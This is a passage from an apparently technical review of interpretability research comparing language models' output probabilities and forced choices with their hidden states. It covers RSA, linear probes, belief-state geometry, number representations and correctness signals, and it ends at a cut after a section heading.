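The outputs reveal the width of the last layer. The logits for many prompts can form a table with one row per token and one column per prompt. This table is the product of the token vectors and the final states, so its rank, the number of independent columns, can't exceed the width. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, has a width of 2,048, so once its table has 2,048 independent columns, every further column is a weighted sum of them.

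In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used this fact to confirm the widths of two older closed OpenAI models, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. On five of six open models, the rank was within one of the known width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which had an effective width of 757 instead of 768, so the diversity condition can fail slightly in a real model. The rank shows nothing about concepts, because the size of the last matrix sets the limit before any training.

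Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a more interesting low-rank pattern by looking beyond the next token. They built a table in which each row is an opening text and each column is a possible continuation paired with a token that could follow it. Each entry is the logit of that token after the opening and continuation together. The width of the last layer doesn't force this table to have a low rank, because the model processes each combination of opening and continuation separately.

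Singular values measure how much each further dimension contributes to such a table. For OLMo-7b, an open model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). If the decay exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of dimensions is enough to reach a chosen accuracy however large the table becomes. Below 0.5, the number has to grow with the table. The smaller OLMo-1b had a decay exponent of about 0.374 before training, and the low-rank pattern emerged early in training.

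But 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the power law held exactly for an unlimited table, it would take about 8,600 dimensions to capture half of the sum of the squared singular values. "Low rank" here means that the rank is low compared with the size of the table, not that there are only a handful of dimensions that could be named.

The pattern seems to depend more on the opening texts than on the particular continuations. When Golowich and colleagues shuffled the continuations into nonsense, many of the linear relationships between openings survived, and different models shared many of them. They also proved that a model's table has a rank of at most d exactly when a much simpler network could produce the same probabilities. That network carries d numbers forward and updates them by a linear rule for each token and position. This is good evidence that a compact summary of the outputs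 exists, but the transformer could still produce those outputs another way.

### Different states with the same next-token probabilities

Hidden states can also contain distinctions that the next-token probabilities lack. Suppose a source repeats 0, 1 and a random digit that is either 0 or 1, and a reader joins at an unknown point in the cycle. If the reader sees 01, the random digit must come next, so 0 and 1 each have a probability of 0.5. If the reader sees 10, the next digit could be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, again with a probability of 0.5 each. If the next digit is 0 in both cases, the source is then certain to produce 0 after 010 and 1 after 100.

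A good predictor therefore has to treat 01 and 10 differently, even though its immediate predictions are the same. A belief state is the reader's set of probabilities for where the source is in its cycle. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small transformers represent such states. One of the sources it used produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. This source has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities.

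The researchers trained a transformer on this source and fitted a linear map from its hidden states to the belief states. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the fitted points (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next-token probabilities explained only 31%. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the map was fitted to match the belief states, and with enough dimensions it could arrange 36 clusters in almost any pattern. The safer conclusion is that the transformer's hidden states distinguish situations that its next-token probabilities do not.

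The researchers found the arrangement only when they joined the hidden states of all the layers, not in the last layer or any other single layer. In a language model that meets the diversity condition, the last layer couldn't hold such distinctions anyway. If two prompts give every token the same probability, the algebra of the identifiability proof shows that their final states are equal. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that final states in six pretrained models vary between contexts with the same most likely token, but those contexts can differ in the probabilities they give to other tokens.

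Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer for the same three-digit source. It predicts perfectly, but its belief states are not arranged linearly, so perfect prediction doesn't require the organisation that training produced. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks, an older design, also develop a linear arrangement, and explains how a transformer's attention mechanism can build one. The sources in Shai and colleagues' experiments had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the belief states would have more dimensions than the model does, so the model could represent them only in compressed form.

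In a forced-choice study, two concepts can therefore produce the same probabilities on one kind of question but different probabilities on a follow-up, just as the predictions after 01 and 10 differ once another 0 is added. Measuring the probabilities at several points in a longer exchange would reveal some of these differences.

Outputs may constrain earlier layers more tightly in some networks. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that outputs nearly determine an earlier layer's states, up to a rigid (distance-preserving) transformation, if the later layers neither stretch nor shrink small differences too much. The transformer trained on the three-digit source appears to violate this condition, because its last layer merges belief states that are distinct when all its layers are taken together.

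## Comparing the map with the model's hidden states

Software can record a downloadable model's hidden states directly, so researchers don't need to infer them from its outputs. But the hidden states are difficult to compare with the model's choices. In Schiekiera and colleagues' study, a hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and a row of forced choices has 4,999, and no number in one corresponds to a number in the other.

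Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by comparing only the relations between items. If violin is closer to cello than to hammer in both maps, the maps count as more similar, whatever their coordinates.

### From hidden states to one correlation

RSA has four steps, which the researcher repeats for each layer:

1. Extract one vector per concept.
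2. Subtract the average of all the vectors from each one.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair, usually as a cosine.
4. Correlate these similarities with those of the same pairs in the behavioural map.

The second step, centring, is necessary because hidden states all point in roughly the same direction, so the cosine between any two words is high whatever the words mean.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers per word, and the hidden states are (10, 3, 1) for violin, (10, 2, −1) for cello, (10, −2, 2) for hammer and (10, −3, −2) for saw. Their average is (10, 0, 0). Centring therefore sets the first number to zero, which removes the shared direction, and leaves the other two unchanged.

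| Pair | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring | Similarity from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin, cello | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Hammer, saw | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Violin, hammer | 0.88 | −0.45 | 0.10 |
| Cello, saw | 0.88 | −0.50 | 0.15 |
| Cello, hammer | 0.88 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Violin, saw | 0.80 | −0.96 | 0.20 |

Write h for a pair's centred cosine, b for its similarity from choices, and h̄ and b̄ for the averages over the six pairs. The correlation is then

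r = Σ(h − h̄)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(b − b̄)²) = 0.684 / √(2.179 × 0.258) = 0.91.

Without centring it would be 0.70. Distances, taken as one minus each similarity, would give the same results.

With only four items, a correlation of 0.91 could be due to chance. Of the 24 ways to assign the four names to one of the maps, three, including the true one, give a correlation of at least 0.91, so the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.125.

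The result also depends on choices that the formula doesn't specify. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) lists the choice of layer, how the software splits words into tokens, and whether a concept's vector comes from its name or from an average of examples. Using the cosine is also a choice, since a linear transformation at the last layer can change every cosine without changing any output.

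### Five thousand nouns

In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Schiekiera and colleagues applied RSA to eight instruction-trained models and the same 5,000 nouns. The models completed more than 17.5 million trials. About 12.5 million were forced choices of 2 words out of 16, and 5 million were free associations, in which the model named five single words for a cue. Asking the free-association question 126 times per cue gave 630 associations, close to the 626 picks from forced choice.

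To stop popular answers from making all the rows look alike, the researchers weighted each answer by the logarithm of a ratio: how often it occurred with that cue, divided by how often its overall popularity would predict. They set negative values to zero. In forced choice, a word that the model picks for 625 of the 5,000 cues gets a weight of about 2.1 (ln 8), one that it picks for half of them gets about 0.7 (ln 2), and one that it picks for all of them gets 0.

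A noun's hidden states depend on the text around it, so Schiekiera and colleagues tried four kinds of text. The table shows the correlation of the resulting hidden-state maps with the two behavioural maps, averaged over all layers and models.

| Text around the noun | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sentences from the web, with the vectors averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| A question about the meaning of the word | 0.43 | 0.18 |
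| The forced-choice instructions, without the 16 candidates | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| The free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Leaving out the candidates should make no difference, because they come after the cue and these models only pass information forward. More surprisingly, the hidden states matched the forced-choice map just as well under the free-association instructions as under the forced-choice ones. The match seems to depend on whether the prompt focuses on the word, rather than on whether it fits the task.

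The text also affected which layers matched best. With the three prompts that focus on the word, the match with forced choice peaked on average about 30% of the way through the network, compared with about 72% for web sentences. The researchers suggest that averaging over many sentences mixes different senses and topics, which dilutes the information about the word.

Individual correlations ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with web sentences to 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions, so a single correlation for "the model" would hide this variation.

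To put the forced-choice result in context, the researchers also compared each model's hidden states with three other maps. The first comes from FastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, and the second from BERT, an early language model from Google. The third, the cross-model consensus, is the average of the hidden-state similarities in the other seven models.

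| Map compared with the hidden states | Average correlation | Shared words among the nearest 5 | Shared words among the nearest 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model consensus | 0.74 | 51% | 56% |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 20% | 29% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 15% | 21% |
| Free association | 0.18 | 18% | below 18% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 16% | 19% |
| Expected by chance | 0 | 0.1% | 4% |

The last two columns measure neighbour overlap. For each noun, the researchers listed the nearest words in each map and counted how many appeared on both lists. On average, only one of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states was also on its forced-choice list, though this is 200 times the chance rate.

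Forced choice matched the hidden states better for common nouns (0.47) than for rarer ones (0.37). The researchers also split the nouns into 21 categories and compared only words within the same category. Forced choice beat free association in 20 categories and tied with it in the remaining one, words for quantities. Its lead was largest for abstract words, at 0.32 for cognition and 0.29 for feelings, and smaller for concrete ones, at 0.15 for animals and 0.10 for food. These figures are differences between the two tasks, so they don't show that the forced-choice map is more accurate for feelings than for food.

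### Why forced choice beat free association

The researchers attribute this to forced choice producing a much denser table of answers. Each candidate appeared only once with a given cue, so the 626 picks were all different words. In free association, the 630 answers contained only about 22 different words per cue, because the models kept repeating the same words.

With about 610 usable picks from 4,999 candidates, two unrelated cues would share about 74 words by chance, and related cues can share more or fewer depending on how closely they are related. In free association, each model used about 18,600 different words. If all of them were equally likely, two unrelated cues would share 0.03 words on average. Most pairs of cues in free association therefore have a cosine similarity of almost exactly zero, and the map can't distinguish a slightly related pair from an unrelated one.

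The effect of compressing the tables supports this account. Reducing each row to a few hundred dimensions, which fills in some of the gaps between related words, improved the match for free association but made little difference to forced choice.

The two tasks also asked different questions. Forced choice asked for the words "most similar or closely related" to the cue, while free association asked for whatever came to mind first. Free association also used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which further reduced the variety of answers. The study did not vary these factors separately, so some of the gap may come from the question or the sampling rather than the density of the table.

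### What the models have in common

The consensus result weakens the case for mapping closed models through their choices. If a closed model's hidden states resemble those of open models, a researcher can predict them with a correlation of 0.74 without asking the closed model anything. Asking it nearly 1.6 million questions gives a correlation of only 0.43. The study describes this as recovering roughly 58% of the consensus's alignment, which is the ratio of the two correlations. Measured by explained variance, the square of the correlation, the share is only about a third.

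The more useful question is therefore whether a model's choices add anything to the consensus. To test this, the researchers divided the nouns into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and fitted a regression that predicted how similar two nouns were in a model's hidden states. FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained 56.9% of the variance for pairs of unseen nouns. Forced choice added 2.2 percentage points on average, and free association added 0.2. (The average for the full regression was 58.7%, only 1.8 points above the baseline, so the averages don't quite add up. The gain is about two points either way.)

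Forced choice contains more information about the hidden states than the regression shows, because the regression counts only what the other three maps lack. Much of the information behind its correlation of 0.43 is shared with those maps. Still, the baseline left 43.1% of the variance unexplained, and forced choice accounted for about a twentieth of that. Most of what could be predicted about one model's map was common to all the models, and their choices revealed only a little about how they differed.

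The gain varied, reaching 15.9 points for Gemma-2-9B with web sentences. The consensus is also weakest for web sentences, with an average correlation of 0.57 compared with about 0.80 for the other prompts, so there was more left for the choices to explain. Without centring, the average gain from forced choice fell to 0.4 points, though it stayed positive for every model.

The choices themselves differ between models. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a noun's row in the map. It was right 99.96% of the time for forced choice and 58.7% for free association, compared with 12.5% by chance. But a model can be recognisable for reasons unrelated to concepts, such as position bias or how often it breaks the rules of the task. Mistral-7B, for example, gave usable answers for only 90% of its picks. Together with the small gain in the regression,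 this suggests that much of what distinguishes a model's choices does not come from differences in its hidden-state map.

### A shared geometry

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the idea that different models arrive at similar internal maps. On this view, capable networks converge because they all learn about the same world, even if one trains on text and another on images.

The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis was weaker than it first appeared. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which similarity scores between models can be too high. Some common measures give higher scores to wider models even when the hidden states are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. For two models with 32 layers each, that is the best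 of 1,024 scores, some of which will be high by chance.

To correct the score, they shuffle the items in one model, repeat the whole search many times, and use the results to set a threshold c that scores rarely exceed by chance. The corrected score is (score − c) / (1 − c), so a best match of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes about 0.07. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger vision and language models largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry. It remained for measures of neighbour overlap, but not for measures of the distances between neighbours.

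In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute that the agreement is only local. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and then counted how many links each pair of models shared. This measure covers the whole map without requiring distances to match, and it too rose with model capability after the correction. Agreement weakened when they also required the shared links to have similar lengths.

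That last result is partly due to how strict the requirement was. If a link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, it keeps 91% of its weight at the most lenient setting but less than 0.01% at the middle one, so models could agree closely on distances and still fail the requirement. The study does establish that models agree on which items are related across the whole map, not just within small neighbourhoods.

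Neither correction gives much reason to doubt the consensus figure of 0.74. Schiekiera and colleagues averaged over layers instead of picking the best one, and RSA correlations average exactly zero when the items are shuffled, however wide the model is. Their models were much more alike than a vision model and a language model are, since all eight are transformers of broadly similar size trained on text. A consensus among them could equally reflect the world or similar training data.

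Xu and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with 66 other open models. The models that identified more than 70% of objects from their definitions had similar hidden-state maps, while the maps of those below 50% differed from one another. The closer a model's map was to that of Llama-3-70B, the better the model did on language and reasoning tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This suggests that Schiekiera and colleagues' consensus might predict the hidden states of a larger model well. However, Xu and colleagues used choices made by people, and did not test whether a larger model's own choices match its hidden states.

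### Larger models and changing maps

The comparison is more complicated if a model has different maps in different contexts. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models of up to 31 billion parameters that the days of the week came in a new order, such as one beginning with Wednesday and Monday. They used RSA to compare the hidden states with two predicted maps, one for the new order and one for the usual week. In each map, the distance between two days was the number of steps between them around the loop.

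Gemma-31B's hidden states at the last token of the prompt correlated with the new order at 0.87 and with the usual order at −0.03. At the token for the day, they still followed the usual order. The model therefore had two different maps of the same words in a single run, and a researcher who read only one of the tokens would have missed the other map.

Smaller models behaved differently. Llama-3.1-8B hardly formed the new map (0.08), and a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters kept the usual map of the week. Results from the models in Schiekiera and colleagues' study may therefore not carry over to larger ones, whose hidden states seem to adapt more to the prompt. Especially for a large model, the hidden states should come from the same prompt as the choices.

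### Whether graded confidence recovers more

Schiekiera and colleagues recorded only which two words the model picked, not the logits. In principle this discards a lot of information, since the logits of 16 candidates give 15 independent differences, including differences between words the model did not pick.

The best evidence that those differences reflect hidden states comes from a study of colours. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed three models between 4 and 12 coloured squares and asked which was most similar to a target colour. They measured confidence as the logit of the chosen square minus the average logit of the others. They then tried to predict confidence from how much more similar the chosen colour was to the target than the other colours were. They calculated this once from the colours' positions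 on a standard colour wheel and once from the model's hidden states for those colours.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with confidence, colour wheel | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with confidence, hidden states | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Choices predicted, colour wheel | 72.3% | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| Choices predicted, hidden states | 74.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |

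The choices alone fit the two maps almost equally well, though for InternVL2.5 they fit the colour wheel slightly better. The logits clearly fit the hidden states better in all three models. However, the colour wheel is a crude measure of how different two colours look, and a better measure might have narrowed the gap. Colours also vary along a few known dimensions, unlike nouns in general.

Wurgaft and colleagues report even higher correlations between full output probabilities and hidden states. They used Llama-3.1-8B and four ordered sets: weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each set they fitted one curve through the average hidden states and another through the average output distributions, then measured distances along each curve. The distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages.

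These figures are less impressive than they look, because distances along two curves that visit the same items in the same order correlate highly almost regardless of the spacing. For example, if the gaps between the 26 letters alternate 1, 2, 1, 2 on one curve and 2, 1, 2, 1 on the other, every gap differs by a factor of two, yet the 325 distances between pairs of letters correlate at 0.997. When the researchers instead used straight-line distances between the hidden states, the correlations with the output curve fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. Gupta and colleagues also found that ordinary text produces almost no points on the curve between the weekdays, which makes distance along it harder to interpret.

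Graded outputs can also diverge from hidden states. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared words with more than one meaning in different contexts, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, it applied the model's final matrix to convert the hidden states into logits. In one model, the average distance between these logits grew from 0.10 in early layers to 0.41 in late ones, even though the hidden states moved closer together again towards the end. A late-layer map based on cosines could therefore miss differences that affect the output.

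Cacioli found a similar mismatch with numbers. In all six models, the hidden-state map fitted better when the predicted distances included an extra gap between 9 and 10, where a second digit appears. But only Gemma and Qwen made this distinction when asked to sort numbers into categories such as "one digit" and "two digits". Llama, Mistral and Phi could not, although the extra gap had improved the fit most for Phi.

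None of these studies maps the same words in the same model with both logits and picks and compares the two maps. Schiekiera and colleagues' design would allow it, since the 313 questions per cue could supply both a map of picks and a map of logit differences. The fair test would be whether the logits add more than 2.2 points to what the consensus already explains. Even if they did, the result would be a correlation. Showing that the hidden states produce the choices would require intervening on those states.

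## Probing hidden states, and where they disagree with choices

RSA compares two whole maps at once. A researcher who is interested in one property, such as whether a word names a musical instrument, can train a linear probe on the hidden states instead. The probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·h + b,

where h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no property, training adjusts w and b until words with the property score above zero and other words below it. For a quantity, such as the size of a number, training brings the scores as close as possible to the quantity itself.

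In the four-word example from the previous section, the centred hidden states were (0, 3, 1) for violin, (0, 2, −1) for cello, (0, −2, 2) for hammer and (0, −3, −2) for saw. A probe with the weights (0, 1, 0) scores them 3, 2, −2 and −3, which separates the instruments from the tools without error. A probe with the weights (0, 0, 1) scores them 1, −1, 2 and −2, which also separates violin and hammer from cello and saw without error, although neither pair forms a recognisable category.

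### What a good score is worth

The obvious safeguard is to test the probe on words it wasn't trained on. If the state for "trumpet" is (0, 2, −2), the instrument probe correctly scores it 2. Violin and hammer have nothing in common that would determine where a trumpet belongs, so the other probe would do no better than chance over many new words.

The researcher has to hold back whole concepts, because new sentences are not enough. If "violin" appears in 50 sentences and 40 of them are in the training set, a probe can recognise the word in the other 10 and repeat the label it memorised. Hewitt and Liang designed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of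 interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that gets 95% on the real labels and 60% on random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. If it got 90% on the random ones, its 95% would not be very informative. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

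*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean result on a task that required a network to track whether a count was odd or even. Probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. States that identify each word very clearly make the labels easy to memorise, which lowers selectivity.

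Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, extracted hidden states for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and trained a probe to predict the logarithm of each number. With 4,096 weights and only 26 values to match, the probe overfitted severely and scored perfectly at every layer. It could almost certainly have fitted 26 random values just as well, so the perfect score doesn't show how the model represents size. The score also couldn't be used to choose a layer, since it was the same for all of them.

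Cacioli acknowledges the problem. As a partial check, the study required a correlation above 0.80 between the main axis of variation among the 26 states and the logarithm of the number. Testing the probe on five or six held-back numbers would have been more direct, because the probe could have failed that test.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe can pass all these tests and still find information that has no effect on the model's choices. The hidden state for "violin" has to identify the word, so a probe might recover that it has six letters. The letter count doesn't help in deciding whether a violin is more like a cello or a hammer, and later layers may not use it.

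To test whether the model uses a property, researchers can steer the hidden states along the direction given by the probe's weights and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length. If the probe's direction shifts a probability by 0.028 and random directions shift it by 0.007 on average, the probe's direction has about four times the effect of a random one.

Cacioli reports those figures for an early layer of Llama-3-8B. The rest of the study shows how far a hidden-state map can differ from a model's choices.

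### A logarithmic scale for numbers

Under Weber's law, a finding from nineteenth-century psychology, the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. A map that follows this law has logarithmic spacing, so 1 is as far from 10 as 100 is from 1,000.

The hidden states of both models that Cacioli originally planned to test, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, fitted logarithmic spacing well. In the best layers of Llama, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances between numbers, compared with 14% to 32% for even spacing. In both models, logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in all 16 of the later layers that the study examined, for durations and physical distances as well as plain numbers.

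The choices were much less uniform. Cacioli asked the models questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger, and estimated the smallest relative difference each model could detect. People typically need a difference of 10% to 25%. Cacioli added Qwen2.5-7B to the study later and asked it only the questions about numbers.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
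| Correct answers, numbers | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Relative difference needed | 20% | 53% | 18% |
| Correct answers, durations | 47.9% | 47.1% | – |
| Correct answers, distances | 49.7% | 50.0% | – |

Only one of the two planned models, Llama, had a threshold in the human range. Qwen, which was not one of the planned models, also had a threshold in that range. Both estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 4% to 36% for Llama and 4% to 153% for Qwen.

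Both models compared durations and distances no better than chance, despite their logarithmic maps. Cacioli calls this "geometry without competence", but the questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days. The hidden states for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. The models may therefore have had trouble converting units rather than comparing amounts. The study plan called for a rerun with a single unit in this situation, but Cacioli didn't carry it out.

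Mixed units also make the maps of durations less impressive. Seconds, minutes, hours and days are already in order of size, so hidden states that reflected little more than the unit's name could look roughly logarithmic.

Another apparent mismatch probably arose because position bias hid a real preference, as it did in the fox example. Mistral scored 50.0% when asked which of two ordinary numerals is larger, such as 47 or 83, because it always favoured the same position. Cacioli concludes that the model represents the numbers' sizes internally but can't use that representation to answer. However, in Cacioli's study of number boundaries, which averaged over both orders of the options, the same version of Mistral got at least 99.9% right on numerals between 4 and 20.

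The intervention produced the most surprising result. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern is relatively weak, pushing along the size direction affected the comparison 4.1 times as much as a random push. At layer 23, where the pattern is strongest, the ratio was only 1.2.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The larger effect was only 2.8 percentage points, and the corresponding ratios for Mistral were 2.9 and 2.3, a much smaller contrast. The direction also came from the probe with the meaningless perfect fit, so a different direction might have worked better in the late layers. By layer 23 the model may already have made the comparison, in which case changing the numbers there would be too late to affect the answer.

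### The step from 9 to 10

Cacioli's study of number boundaries, which the earlier sections used for its hidden-state maps, also measured confidence. It compared pairs of numbers on the same side of the 9/10 boundary with pairs that straddle it. The comparison is fair only if the pairs have the same ratio. For example, 8 and 10 straddle the boundary and 12 and 15 don't, but the larger number is 1.25 times the smaller in both pairs.

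| Model | Gain in map fit from an extra gap at 9/10 | Confidence, same side | Confidence, across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.023 | 7.77 | 8.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 10.16 | 10.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 8.44 | 8.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 20.70 | 20.94 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.032 | 0.061 | 0.075 |

Confidence, measured as the size of the logit difference, was significantly higher across the boundary in five of the six models. The exception was Phi, whose hidden-state map gained the most from the extra gap. Cacioli takes this as another case of hidden-state geometry that isn't reflected in the output.

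But Phi wasn't really doing the task. Its accuracy was at chance once Cacioli averaged over both orders, and a logit difference of 0.005 is practically a tie. The base version of Llama, one of the five models counted as showing the effect, is weak support because it was also at chance and chose by position. The other four could compare the numbers, and all of them showed the effect, but it was significant at only two to four of the six ratios tested. It also made no practical difference to their answers, which were almost always right.

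The size of the gap in the hidden states was a poor guide to the size of the effect on confidence. Llama had the smallest gain in fit but the largest rise in confidence. This comparison is crude because logits are on a different scale in each model.

Cacioli also tested whether any familiar category would produce such a gap, using temperatures from −20 to 100°C with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C. An extra gap there made the fit worse in all six models, by 0.009 to 0.069. The likely reason is that the number of digits doesn't change between 21 and 23, as it does between 9 and 10. At 100, where a third digit appears, the gain from an extra gap was 4 to 13 times as large as at 10.

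The clearest "category" in these hidden states seems to come from how people write numbers rather than from what the numbers mean. The temperature control is limited because it covers only the hidden-state maps, not confidence, and because "hot" is a vague category that starts at a different point for tea than for weather. A sharper category might have produced a gap.

The intervention, run only on Llama, again had its largest effects in the early layers. Pushing along the category direction raised confidence by 0.621 at layer 5, lowered it by 0.242 at layer 8 and changed it by only 0.018 at layer 16. Random pushes changed it by less than 0.01. The same kind of push had opposite effects at layers 5 and 8, which is a reason not to treat the probe's direction as the category itself.

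All the models in the two studies have between 3.8 and 9.2 billion parameters. Larger models may behave differently, since size made a large difference in David and Fomin's weekday experiment.

### Correctness that the output doesn't show

Cacioli used probes to find structure that the choices did not seem to reflect. Hidden states can also contain information that would improve the answers. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. "Confidence" in the title means an internal signal of whether an answer is correct, not confidence in the output.

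The researchers' main test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with right and wrong answers. They fed the answers to the model and trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the hidden state at the last token. They kept all the answers to a question in the same split, so no test question appeared in the training data. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97, depending on the model.

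Methods based on outputs did much worse than the probes. In the four models compared, none of them scored above 0.64, while the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. One output method asks the model whether an answer is true and reads the probability of "True". Another samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. A model that has absorbed a misconception will be confident in the wrong answer, so its output confidence can't reveal the error.

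The advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, the probability of "True" scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three other question sets, and a classifier based on hidden states scored 0.91 to 0.97, so Cho and colleagues do not claim that internal signals are better in general. Output confidence misses something mainly when the model is confidently wrong, which seems unlikely to be a problem for similarity questions about violins and cellos.

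The internal signal has a simple shape. The researchers averaged the states for right and wrong answers separately, then assigned each new state to the nearer average. In a well-chosen subspace of 2 to 8 dimensions, this method performed within 0.02 of a trained probe. Adding dimensions made the results worse. On GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with 3 dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

Cho and colleagues conclude that correctness occupies only a few dimensions. But more dimensions also make overfitting easier when labels are scarce, so the decline doesn't prove the other dimensions are irrelevant. A probe on all 768 dimensions of GPT-2, with a penalty on large weights, scored 0.80, higher than any of the reduced versions.

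A bigger problem is that the probes didn't transfer. When trained on TruthfulQA and tested on three other collections, they averaged between 0.39 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored below chance, at 0.18 to 0.47, though probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval were almost at right angles, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA may have learned to recognise popular misconceptions rather than wrong answers in general.

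Training on several collections at once raised the average on a held-out collection to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models with at least a billion parameters. This suggests that those models have some signal of correctness that is shared across collections. The same training barely helped the three GPT-2 models, but they are smaller and also lack instruction training, so the study can't separate the effects of size and instruction training.

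Cho and colleagues also pushed Qwen2-7B's hidden states along the correctness direction while it wrote its own answers. The error rate changed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest push one way and the strongest push the other, compared with less than one point for random directions. The signal therefore has some effect on what the model writes, though most of its errors remained. Erasing the direction reduced the probe's AUROC to about 0.5, which the paper describes as showing that the subspace is necessary. This shows that a probe needs the subspace to detect correctness, but it doesn't establish whether the model needs it to answer.

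### The number of dimensions in a decision

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, also counted dimensions, but without training a probe. They gave 28 open models multiple-choice questions and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's hidden states at each layer. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally. For example, a thread wound through a three-dimensional room has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

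One of their estimators uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. If r is the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first, then for evenly scattered points in d dimensions

P(ratio ≤ r) = 1 − r^(−d).

The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.04 in twenty. The two distances become more nearly equal as d increases, and the researcher can estimate d from the observed ratios.

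The estimated dimensions mostly fell between 5 and 37, in models whose hidden states have 768 to 4,096 numbers. Each layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, adds its output to the hidden state. The dimension of these outputs typically rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell. The researchers also applied the model's final matrix to each layer's hidden states to see when the model reached an answer. On many tasks, accuracy jumped at or just after the peak in dimension.

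Joshi and colleagues suggest that models compress the question just before they commit to a choice, but they describe the evidence as correlational. The dimension at the last layer correlated only very weakly with accuracy, and the correlation disappeared among models that beat the baseline.

The fall in dimension could also come from the answer format. At the end of a lettered question, the model only has to produce A, B, C or D, so the last token's hidden state doesn't need to keep all its information about the question. In that case, a low dimension there wouldn't show that the model's concepts themselves fit into a few dimensions. However, the researchers found a similar, more gradual pattern in arithmetic problems without options, so the format is unlikely to be the full explanation.

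### Right angles between animals and mammals

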